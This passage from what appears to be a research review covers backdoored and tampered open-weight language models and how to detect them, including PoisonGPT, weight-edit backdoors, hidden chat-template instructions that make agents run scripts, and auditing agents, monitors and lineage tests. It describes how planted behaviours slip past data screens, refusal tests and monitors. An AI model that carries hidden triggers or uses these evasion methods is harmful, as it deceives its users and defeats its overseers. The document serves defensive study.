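The researchers then audited the models by questioning them in five ways. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name found nothing, even when they knew what kind of user set off the behaviour. When they knew the name, no single technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Reading the training data worked better. In a sample of 100 conversations from a set that was 12.5% poisoned, a monitoring model rated seven at its highest level of concern, and five of those were poisoned. But these poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence, and such a monitor would have much less to notice in Chaudhari and colleagues' adverts.

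Asking a model about a hidden behaviour is not a reliable way to find it either. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours for *AuditBench*, including secret loyalties to a country, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An automated investigator was best at finding the behaviours when other models wrote varied prompts for it to try.

### Asking the same question twice

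A tester can look for unequal treatment by asking pairs of questions that differ only in the group or subject named, such as the same symptoms from a South Asian and a white patient, or the same request for a speech from supporters of two parties. Each answer may look fine alone, so the tester has to compare them. Anthropic published a set of such pairs for politics in 2025, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds 3,240 more across 60 subjects. Refusals are easy to count. To measure slant, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a model to score the asymmetry between the two answers from 0 to 2.

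Lamerton and Roger found that comparing politicians could confirm a loyalty they already suspected. When they gave auditors every detail and changed only the politician, the behaviour appeared 18% of the time for the right politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. The comparison was necessary because, in a separate set of 20 audits, the smallest model gave apparently loyal replies 70% of the time before any tampering.

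Ordinary models can also treat countries unequally. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models disputed the facts for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, while other models did so in at most 2.8%. No evidence suggests that anyone had tampered with the Qwen models, so a gap shows unequal treatment but does not prove an attack. A tester who suspects tampering should run the same pairs on the original model. *Poli-Bias* also includes control pairs that reword the opening sentence but keep the same country, to measure how much answers vary for non-political reasons.

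The tester must also keep the asker's apparent identity the same. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), most answers moved right when the asker claimed to be conservative, but hardly moved when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

### How many questions are enough?

If a tester asks each group different questions, the number needed per group is approximately

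n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates. The factor of 7.85 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

| Rates to tell apart | Gap | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 25% refused | 23 points | about 30 |
| 2% and 7% refused | 5 points | about 270 |
| 2% and 5% refused | 3 points | about 590 |
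| 50% and 53% favourable | 3 points | about 4,350 |

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* used 100 questions per group, which was plenty to detect a gap of 23 percentage points but would usually miss a gap of 3. An attacker who settles for a small bias is therefore much harder to catch. In a résumé filter that handles a million applications from the targeted group, a 3-point gap would still deny 30,000 people a fair reading.

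Asking both groups the same questions helps most when the rates are near 50%. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs. Both answers are favourable in 485 pairs, neither in 455, only group A's in 45, and only group B's in 15, so the rates are 53% and 50%. With separate questions for each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −1.4 to 7.4 points, which includes zero. With pairs, only the 60 that differ add uncertainty, and the interval is 1.5 to 4.5 points. The questions must be truly different, because asking one question 1,000 times shows only how the model treats that question.

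All this assumes that the tester knows which group to ask about. A tester with 50 candidate groups would expect two or three false alarms at the usual 5% standard. Lowering the risk of a false alarm to 0.1% per group roughly doubles the sample, to about 1,270 questions per group for a gap between 2% and 5%, or 64,000 for all 50 groups. A program can easily ask that many short questions. A loyalty like the one Lamerton and Roger trained is harder to find, because the tester has to guess the politician and the kind of user together and hold a whole conversation each time. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each check, so testing every combination of 50 politicians and 50 kinds of user would take 50,000 audits.

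## Tampered models passed to people who trust them

An attacker who plants a bias or a hidden loyalty in a model has to get other people to run it. Most people who use open-weight models download them from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model. In 2023, two people at Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to trace where models come from, used the site to show how a tampered model could reach the public.

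### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. When asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin. Huynh and Hardouin uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the "h", so anyone who mistyped the developer's name could have downloaded the altered model.

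To show that screening would miss the change, Huynh and Hardouin ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Accuracy differed by only 0.1%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing. A history test wouldn't have helped much either. If one question in 10,000 concerned the first moon landing, getting it wrong would lower the score by 0.01 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin also reported no results for related facts, such as who walked on the moon second, so the edit may have damaged some of those.

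People downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it for breaking the site's terms of service, according to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023). Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that the site forbids intentionally deceptive content. She said Mithril's framing served as an advertisement for the company, but agreed that current ways of examining models can miss important behaviour.

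Huynh, then Mithril's chief executive, conceded that the harm was slight. He thought the people who downloaded the model knew about the change and wanted to study it, and that hardly anyone would have dropped the "h" by accident. The fake page warned that it wasn't the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, although it didn't mention the false answer. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how many people a look-alike name would fool, but it does show that Hugging Face's checks in 2023 didn't stop Mithril from uploading an altered model.

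### A weight edit compared with fine-tuning

Huynh and Hardouin edited the model with ROME (rank-one model editing) instead of fine-tuning it. ROME calculates a change to one table of the model's parameters so that the internal signal for one subject leads to a new answer. The change is the product of one column and one row of numbers, the smallest possible version of the correction that LoRA learns. It affects other signals roughly in proportion to how much they resemble that subject's, so answers to unrelated questions barely change.

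A single edit of this kind changes one association. Fine-tuning can teach a behavior that carries over to new cases, which an attacker needs to make a coding assistant write insecure code. Fine-tuning also tends to have more side effects. For example, the attack that used code formatting as a trigger made the models somewhat worse at coding.

Well-chosen training data can limit the side effects of tampering. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada fine-tuned five open-weight models to repair security flaws in code. When the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the models also inserted a harmless extra line. About a third of the 2,500 training examples contained that line. The others were ordinary repairs, many to similar software, which taught the models when to leave it out. All five models added the line to all 613 Linux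 repairs and to none of the 328 others, and they still made the correct repair each time. Training cost about $30.

Zero cases in 328 are consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.9%. The two repairs Mada shows are short, generic functions under real Linux file names, so the models may have learned to recognise the file names rather than the code. Mada's employer, AISLE, sells a security product to companies that run open models, so, like Mithril, it had a commercial interest in the result.

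Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, measured how far weight edits and fine-tuning shift a model's predictions, using the KL divergence averaged over eight fixed prompts. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Model | Change | KL divergence |
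|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.78 billion parameters) | Weight edit that plants a hidden response | 0.000015 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Weight edit | 0.926 |
| GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 0.862 |
| GPT-2 | Two such fine-tuned copies, compared with each other | 0.057 |

The edit to Phi-2 changed about 5,600 parameters, or 0.0002% of the total, and the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same at every position tested. Harmless fine-tuning shifted GPT-2's predictions more than 50,000 times as much as the edit shifted Phi-2's, but the two models are very different. On GPT-2, the weight edit shifted predictions slightly more than fine-tuning did, so editing isn't always more precise. The tests also covered only eight prompts, a small sample of what users might ask.

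Newer edits can plant a conditional behaviour instead of a single false fact. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a language model designed edits to three small models, which then misbehaved in up to 99.2% of the intended cases, while their accuracy on multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 points. An overall score can also hide changes that cancel out, such as when an edit corrects 30 wrong answers and makes 30 right answers wrong. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes planting a hidden command in a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could spot such edits in the weights.

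### When the attacker and the user are different people

Someone who removes a model's refusals for personal use can put up with some damage to the model, and knows what has changed. An attacker who wants strangers to choose a model and keep using it needs it to work well, or they will switch to one of the many alternatives. Mada's models worked well enough that a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved their work.

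The model usually has to keep its refusals too, so that it passes a simple safety test, as did the models trained to refuse requests about chosen groups. It must also pass any other checks a downloader is likely to run. According to Mada, development teams typically try a model on a sample of tasks and see whether the output looks right. This works for faults that appear often. If a planted behaviour appears in one request in 1,000, a trial of 50 typical requests has about a 5% chance of triggering it. A trial of 1,000 requests has a 63% chance, but someone still has to recognise the bad answer.

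The planted behaviour also has to survive what users do to the model after downloading it. Many run compressed copies, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and some fine-tune the model further. Tanveer warns against assuming that an edit will survive these changes. In one test, Phi-2 still gave the hidden response after pruning removed 1% of its parameters.

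An attacker has less to disguise when targeting people who want a model without refusals. They expect it to answer harmful requests and have already accepted a stranger's changes to the weights, so a difference from the original wouldn't alarm them.

### How many altered models are in circulation?

Many models on Hugging Face openly advertise that somebody has removed their refusals. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched for them on behalf of 10a Labs, a security company. They found 12,360 repositories (the site's word for a published project) from January 2024 to early March 2026 that were linked to removing safety training:

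| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original models with safety training removed | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Blends of such models with others | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |

The total counts repositories, so several may hold versions of the same model. GPT-5 sorted the search results, and no human checked its decisions. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a tool that automates abliteration came out. The rate then rose to about 338 a month.

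*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. Only 16.52% of the uncensored models carried the site's warning that they were not for all audiences. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that more than 6,500 models had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. This is the most direct count of models whose makers state the change. It is lower than the 2025 figure partly because a model can lack refusals without having such a tag.

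Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for either purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in October 2026 Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive hacking. The company left up other models with similar descriptions and did not answer questions about why it treated them differently.

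These figures cover alterations that somebody announced or that a search could recognise, so they don't measure how many models have changes their makers kept secret. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026 (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Fine-tuned versions are so common there that being one is no reason for suspicion.

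Compressed copies could help a secretly altered model spread. Garcia and colleagues found that others had repackaged each uncensored original 2.4 times on average, and that three accounts had made 52% of the copies. The largest account takes requests from the public and is partly automated. If it compressed a tampered model, the copy would appear under a name many users already trust, and would remain even if the site removed the original.

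### The fake OpenAI model and other real attacks

In May 2026, a criminal used a fake model page on a much larger scale than Mithril had. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, describes the attack in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026). In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS then published a repository with the same name and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The fake page added an instruction to run a script, which downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers.

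The repository carried malware that stole the passwords of users who ran the script, even if they never used the model. HiddenLayer did not report any change to a model's behaviour, so this was not a PoisonGPT-style attack.

The page reached first place on the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says the attacker almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The download figure is therefore a poor estimate of the number of victims, and popularity proves little about a model. HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories under another account. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled access to the fake Privacy Filter.

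In November 2026, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on the site and found something closer to altered behaviour in five models. Their chat templates, the small programs that arrange a conversation into the text a model reads, added malicious instructions that never appeared in the chat window. Two of the models produced replies telling users to run a command that would start spyware hidden at the end of the model file. The other three had instructions for AI agents to download and run a script when a user typed a common phrase.

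The five models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, though some people may have downloaded them more than once. The attackers did not change the weights, and Düzgün's tool could remove the malicious parts without changing them either. All five models were advertised as uncensored (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026), so the attackers did target people who had already accepted a stranger's changes. Hugging Face has since blocked the models (Dobler, *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, 2026).

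Another November case involved fake models with no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that published password-stealing programs as models. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker covertly altering a model's weights to harm the people who downloaded it. Mada says that this has "already happened in the wild", but cites PoisonGPT, which was a demonstration. Criminals probably gain more from ordinary malware, because they can use a stolen password immediately, while a biased or insecure answer helps them only if the user acts on it.

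The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none. Düzgün could scan 3.27 million repositories because a program can recognise a suspicious template or extra data at the end of a file. Altered weights have no such obvious mark, because they are only numbers, and harmless fine-tuning changes them too. A victim who received a bad answer would probably assume the model had made an ordinary mistake.

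### Hashes, signatures and a model's lineage

A downloader can check where a model came from before testing how it behaves. The simplest way is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from every byte of a file. With the common SHA-256 method, changing one of GPT-J's 6 billion parameters would produce a completely different hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one the developer published, the two files are almost certainly identical.

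A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. As Tanveer points out, a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. Mithril could have printed the correct hash of PoisonGPT on its fake page, and every download would have matched it. Checking the file against the hash on EleutherAI's own page would have exposed the change, but a user who had mistyped the name would first have had to find the real page.

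A digital signature also shows who approved the exact file, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Hugging Face accounts give a similar assurance, since only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to EleutherAI's page. Neither measure protects a user who trusts the wrong account or key, and an attacker can sign a tampered model with their own key. The real developer could also have trained the model on data that somebody had poisoned, or planted the harmful behaviour deliberately. The hash and signature would still be valid in either case.

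Many models on the site are derivatives, so their files are supposed to differ from the original. A lineage test asks instead whether one model descends from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models the same random prompts and calculate

μ = prompts on which both models choose the same next token / all prompts

They also compare the suspected descendant with several unrelated models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it agrees with its claimed parent on 610 of 1,000 prompts and with no unrelated model on more than 340. That gap is too large to be chance, so the test finds a family link. If it agreed with the claimed parent on only 350, the test would find no link.

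In trials on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the links the test reported were real, and the test found 80% to 90% of the real links. The researchers assumed that nobody was trying to hide a model's origins. They acknowledge that someone could defeat the test by adding noise to the answers or retraining the model heavily.

The test would correctly identify PoisonGPT as a descendant of GPT-J, which might falsely reassure a buyer. Careful tampering makes this link easier to confirm, because the altered model's answers stay close to the original's. Tanveer's edited Phi-2 predicted the same next token as the original at every position tested, so μ would be 100% on those prompts.

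Lineage tests are more useful after someone discovers a tampered model, when they can help find its undisclosed descendants. A model may have several ancestors, especially if its maker blended other models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore tests for all of them at once, and its benchmark covers 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters.

A user with a trusted copy of the original can also subtract one set of weights from the other. This shows every number that changed, but not what the changes do. The changes are easier to inspect when they come as a separate adapter, because the user can compare the model's answers with and without it. Once someone has merged the adapter into the weights, there is no separate part to remove.

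Mithril proposed a stronger proof that would tie a model's weights to the data and code that produced them. Repeating the training can't provide this proof, because small differences between machines change the final weights, and the cost would often be too high. The proof would have exposed PoisonGPT, whose weights did not come from EleutherAI's training run alone. But it would also certify a model trained on poisoned data, so someone would still have to read the data and recognise the problem.

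## Which safety checks notice which goals

A company that sells hosted fine-tuning can screen a customer's training data, test the finished model on harmful requests, compare it with the original, and monitor its outputs in use. People who download a stranger's model can usually run only the tests and the comparison, because the attacker keeps the training data and no provider monitors a model on a private computer.

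### What providers say they check

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, OpenAI tests each model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. The "propaganda" category covers praise or help for ideologies that break OpenAI's policies. If too many answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was responsible. None of the 13 descriptions mentions insecure code, recited books or refusals aimed at one group. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations too.

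This test will soon be rarely used because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. OpenAI will also shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, along with their base models.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes automatic checks before and after training. Software first screens the data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and unfairness, and the job fails if anything exceeds a set severity. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same four kinds of harm. Customers can't change the thresholds. The page lists only GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, although Microsoft also offers fine-tuning of open-weight models such as gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. An attacker could avoid the checks by downloading an open-weight model and fine-tuning it elsewhere.

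### Screening the training data

Screening software usually judges each training example separately, so it can pass a malicious file in which every example looks harmless. For *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make five harmless and eight malicious versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, copying the attacks from earlier research. All eight attacks got past OpenAI's checks.

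OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the eight malicious datasets. The two with the most flagged examples were built on HelpSteer, a public collection of ordinary helpful conversations. The tool flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer alone, including a rambling passage about death, so an honest customer who uploaded it would have had more examples flagged than most of the attackers. In one of those two datasets, the attacker's own examples made up 1% of the total, and the tool flagged none of them.

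Customers complain about false alarms. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users report that the company rejected files they describe as clean. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that the same dataset and settings that once produced a passing model later produced a failing one. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. Outsiders can't check these accounts, because only the customers and OpenAI have seen the data.

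Attackers can pursue several of these goals without harmful text in the training data, using persuasive conversations or plot summaries, for example. A specialised screen such as a code scanner can do better than a general check for harmful text, but the provider has to anticipate the kind of harm before choosing the screen.

### Testing the finished model

Egler and colleagues tested their models on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, with GPT-4o as the judge. Many of the malicious models looked fairly safe, because they misbehaved only when a request resembled their training data. One gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests in ordinary wording and to 84% when the researchers added the instructions from its training data. The original model gave no harmful answers with the same instructions.

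A harmlessly fine-tuned model can do worse than a maliciously fine-tuned one on a test that measures how often models give harmful answers. In one audit, training GPT-4.1 on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, raised its rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 7.33%. A GPT-4o model with a hidden trigger gave harmful answers to 6.33% of requests without the trigger and 40.33% with it. A provider that tested without the trigger and rejected models above 7% would have blocked the harmless model and released the malicious one.

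### An AI agent that can read everything

The researchers then asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to investigate each job as a human auditor might. It could read examples from the training data, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions, and run the 330-request test in ordinary wording or in wording adapted to the data. It could also run short programs and ask for a summary of the whole dataset. It then gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10.

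To see which tools mattered, Egler and colleagues repeated the experiment with different combinations of tools, in more than 1,400 audits. For each combination, the agent audited every model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious models and 100 of harmless ones. A provider would choose a threshold and block any fine-tuning job that scored at or above it. The false positive rate here is the share of the 100 audits of harmless models that wrongly flagged the model.

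| What the agent could use | Attacks caught, no false alarms | Attacks caught, 1% false positives | Attacks caught, 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and refusal test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
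| Data, questions and adapted refusal test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus short programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 19.4% when it could run only the refusal test. The training data was the most useful single source of evidence because the agent could find a suspicious pattern in the examples, put a harmful request into the same pattern, and send it to both the original and the fine-tuned model. If only the fine-tuned model complied, the agent had strong evidence of an attack.

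Checks that used questions alone were nearly useless. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model and its original but has never seen the training data is in roughly this position. They could still run the refusal test, which did better.

Summaries helped because the agent read only one example at a time. If 10 of 1,000 examples are malicious and the agent reads 20 at random, it has about an 18% chance of seeing any of them. A cheaper model, Claude 3 Haiku, summarised the data in batches of 100, and its summaries led the agent to an attack it usually missed without them. The hardest attack to catch used data with no readable trace of the attacker's purpose. In one audit, the model fine-tuned on that data gave fewer harmful answers than the original, 4.33% against 5.33%.

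The 56.2% detection rate would have fallen to 6.2% if one more harmless audit had scored 9. A 1% false positive rate on 100 harmless audits allows only one false alarm, so the provider would have had to raise the threshold from 9 to 10. This sensitivity probably explains why the short programs seemed to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, although the agent sometimes used them only to pick random line numbers or write itself notes. At a 5% false positive rate, detection with and without the programs differed by 0.6 points.

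Repeating the audit made the results steadier. The researchers ran ten audits with only the data and the questions, then gave the reports to an eleventh agent, which could investigate further before giving the final score. This caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for one agent with the same tools. A simple audit takes several minutes and costs about $1, and the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so eleven audits would add about 9% to the price.

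The choice of auditor also matters. Given only the data and the questions, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, against 20.3% for Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely raised false alarms but couldn't get the malicious models to misbehave. The researchers avoided the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse some of the material. Today's models would probably audit better than any of these if their safeguards let them do the work.

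### Why harmless models looked malicious

The five harmless models were trained on Alpaca, HelpSteer, texts in Kashmiri, a dataset linking proteins to diseases, and insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The agent found real flaws in some of them.

The Kashmiri model refused harmful requests in English, French and German, but answered them in Kashmiri with garbled text. One audit gave it a 4. The protein model made short, confident claims about disease where the original model gave cautious answers, and it answered questions the original refused about turning proteins into weapons. One audit gave it a 6. Egler and colleagues also note that a skilled enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model, so a more capable auditing agent could raise more false alarms.

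The agent scored how dangerous each model was, but the study judged those scores by whether the training was an attack. A careless customer can produce a model as dangerous as a malicious customer's. The clearest case is the teaching model. The researchers classed it as harmless because training on that data does not make a model broadly misaligned, but the agent found that it also wrote vulnerable code for people who had not asked for any, so a warning would have been useful to a programmer using it.

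In the published excerpts, the teaching model scored 6. The malicious insecure-code model scored 8, although the agent had found security flaws in nearly all of its sensitive code. A provider with a threshold of 9 would have released both models.

### How many alarms would be real?

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are honest, so even a small false positive rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious. With all its tools, the agent would catch about 56 of them and flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, which is 999. Only 56 of the 1,055 alarms, about 5%, would be real. In general,

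share of alarms that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of jobs that are malicious, s is the share of attacks caught and f is the false positive rate.

| Check | Malicious jobs in 100,000 | False positive rate | Attacks caught | Harmless jobs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test only | 100 | 1% | 19 | 999 | 2% |
| Agent with all tools | 100 | 1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
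| Agent with all tools | 1,000 | 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| Agent with far fewer false alarms | 100 | 0.056% | 56 | 56 | 50% |

Blocking every flagged job would turn away about 18 honest customers for each attacker caught. Having a person review each flagged job is more reasonable. At half an hour each, the 1,055 reviews would take one person about 13 weeks, which a large company could manage. The check would still miss 44 attackers, and those it caught might return under other names.

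The false alarm rate is very uncertain, because one false alarm in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%, or about 25 to 5,400 flagged customers. Even that range assumes the audits were independent, but they covered only five harmless models, 20 times each. To be confident that the rate was below 0.056%, a provider would need to audit more than 5,300 different harmless jobs without a false alarm. Providers have such jobs in their records, so they could measure the rate better than outside researchers can.

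The calculation also applies mainly to one kind of attacker. To confirm that each attack had worked, Egler and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, even for the models trained on insecure code. Attackers who want to recover a novel or slant an assistant's politics might never make such requests, so the agent might catch far fewer of them.

### Eight behaviours instead of one score

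The EMERGE benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares fine-tuned models with their originals on a wider range of behaviour. It has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, producing 104 models.

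The benchmark leaves out test items on the same subject as the training data, to measure how far the harm spreads. It therefore measures an attack's side effects and mostly does not measure what the attacker trained the model to do. For 12 of the datasets, models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed.

The original models already misbehaved at different rates, so EMERGE measures each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

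shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. If a model deceived 60% of the time before training and 77% afterwards, its shift is 0.17 / 0.40, or 0.425. The same shift would raise a behaviour's rate from 2% to about 44%. The original models' deception rates were between 46% and 70%, so their large shifts in deception are smaller rises in percentage points than they seem.

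| Model | Average shift, all eight behaviours | Deception | Discrimination | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.698 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.333 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.207 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.170 | 0.173 |
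| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.000 |

Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B have similar averages, but only the Qwen model became noticeably more sycophantic. Gemma 4 31B has a larger deception shift than Qwen3 8B, even though it looks almost unaffected on average. A provider that tested Gemma 4 31B for abusive or dangerous content would have found little.

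The results at the two ends of the table may be misleading. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The training may have affected Qwen3.8 27B less because of the model's unusual design, since the LoRA adapter changed the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Another training method might affect it more.

The researchers also gave every fine-tuned model the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues had used to measure emergent misalignment. Scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, so they are a reasonable guide to how much a model has changed, but a poor guide to which behaviours have changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median of the largest difference within a pair was 0.28, four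 times what the choice of test items would produce by chance.

Models trained on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions, but their discrimination scores shifted by 0.18. Models trained on bad mathematics answers also averaged 0.00, but their deception scores shifted by 0.31. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers asked the eight questions only after training and so couldn't subtract the original models' scores. They trained each combination once and used two language models as judges, which one person helped to validate. Small differences between models therefore mean little, though a gap as large as the one in sycophancy is hard to attribute to noise.

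### Comparing the insides of two models

Any check on a model's answers can miss a new behaviour if the tester doesn't ask a question that reveals it. Comparing the model's internals before and after fine-tuning could help, because fine-tuning changes the parameters whether or not the tester finds such a question.

A comparison of activations is easier to interpret than a comparison of weights. The tester runs the same texts through both models, records the activations and calculates

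shift = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

A sparse autoencoder can then break this shift down into features that a person may be able to name. Wang and colleagues used this method to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, which gave an earlier warning than the model's answers did.

False alarms are a problem here too, because harmless training also shifts the features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmless fine-tuning moves each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that a tester sees one feature rise by 0.18. If the tester had chosen that feature beforehand, a rise that large would occur by chance in only about one in 6,300 harmless models. But Wang and colleagues compared about 2.1 million features, so roughly 330 would rise that far by chance in a single harmless model. To expect fewer than one false alarm, the tester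 would have to ignore any rise below about 0.25, and so would miss subtler attacks.

In practice, a tester can watch a short list of features already linked to harm. This suits emergent misalignment, where researchers know what to look for, but a provider may have no feature on its list for reciting novels or refusing one ethnic group. The result also depends on the texts the tester feeds in, since a dormant behaviour may leave little trace in the activations until something triggers it. Detectors that use weights or activations did badly against planted refusals, as described under "Models trained to refuse or mislead on chosen subjects". They did not compare each adapter or prompt with the original model, so a direct comparison might do better.

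Egler and colleagues gave their agent no access to model internals and list such comparisons, known as model diffing, as future work, so their study doesn't show how much they would add to the 56.2%. A provider has both sets of weights and could test this on its own models, as could anyone who has the original of an open-weight model.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring has an advantage over every test because it doesn't require guessing the trigger. The attacker eventually has to supply the trigger to use the model, and the harmful answer is then visible to the monitor.

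AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that look for harmful content when customers deploy these models on Amazon's cloud service. The process is fully automated, so no person reads the inputs or outputs. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which covers another of the company's AI services, AWS may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. Customers with confidential data will prefer the stricter privacy rule for Nova Forge models, but under that rule nobody can settle a doubtful alarm by reading the conversation.

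A monitor is more likely to catch an attacker who collects more harmful answers. If it recognises 30% of harmful answers and each gives it an independent chance, an attacker who collects 20 will escape notice about 0.08% of the time. In practice the chances aren't independent, since a monitor that can't interpret one of an attacker's answers will probably miss the next. False alarms from honest customers also accumulate. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, a company whose assistant writes 10,000 harmless answers a day will set off about ten alarms daily. The provider would have to compare the rate of alarms between customers instead of acting on each one.

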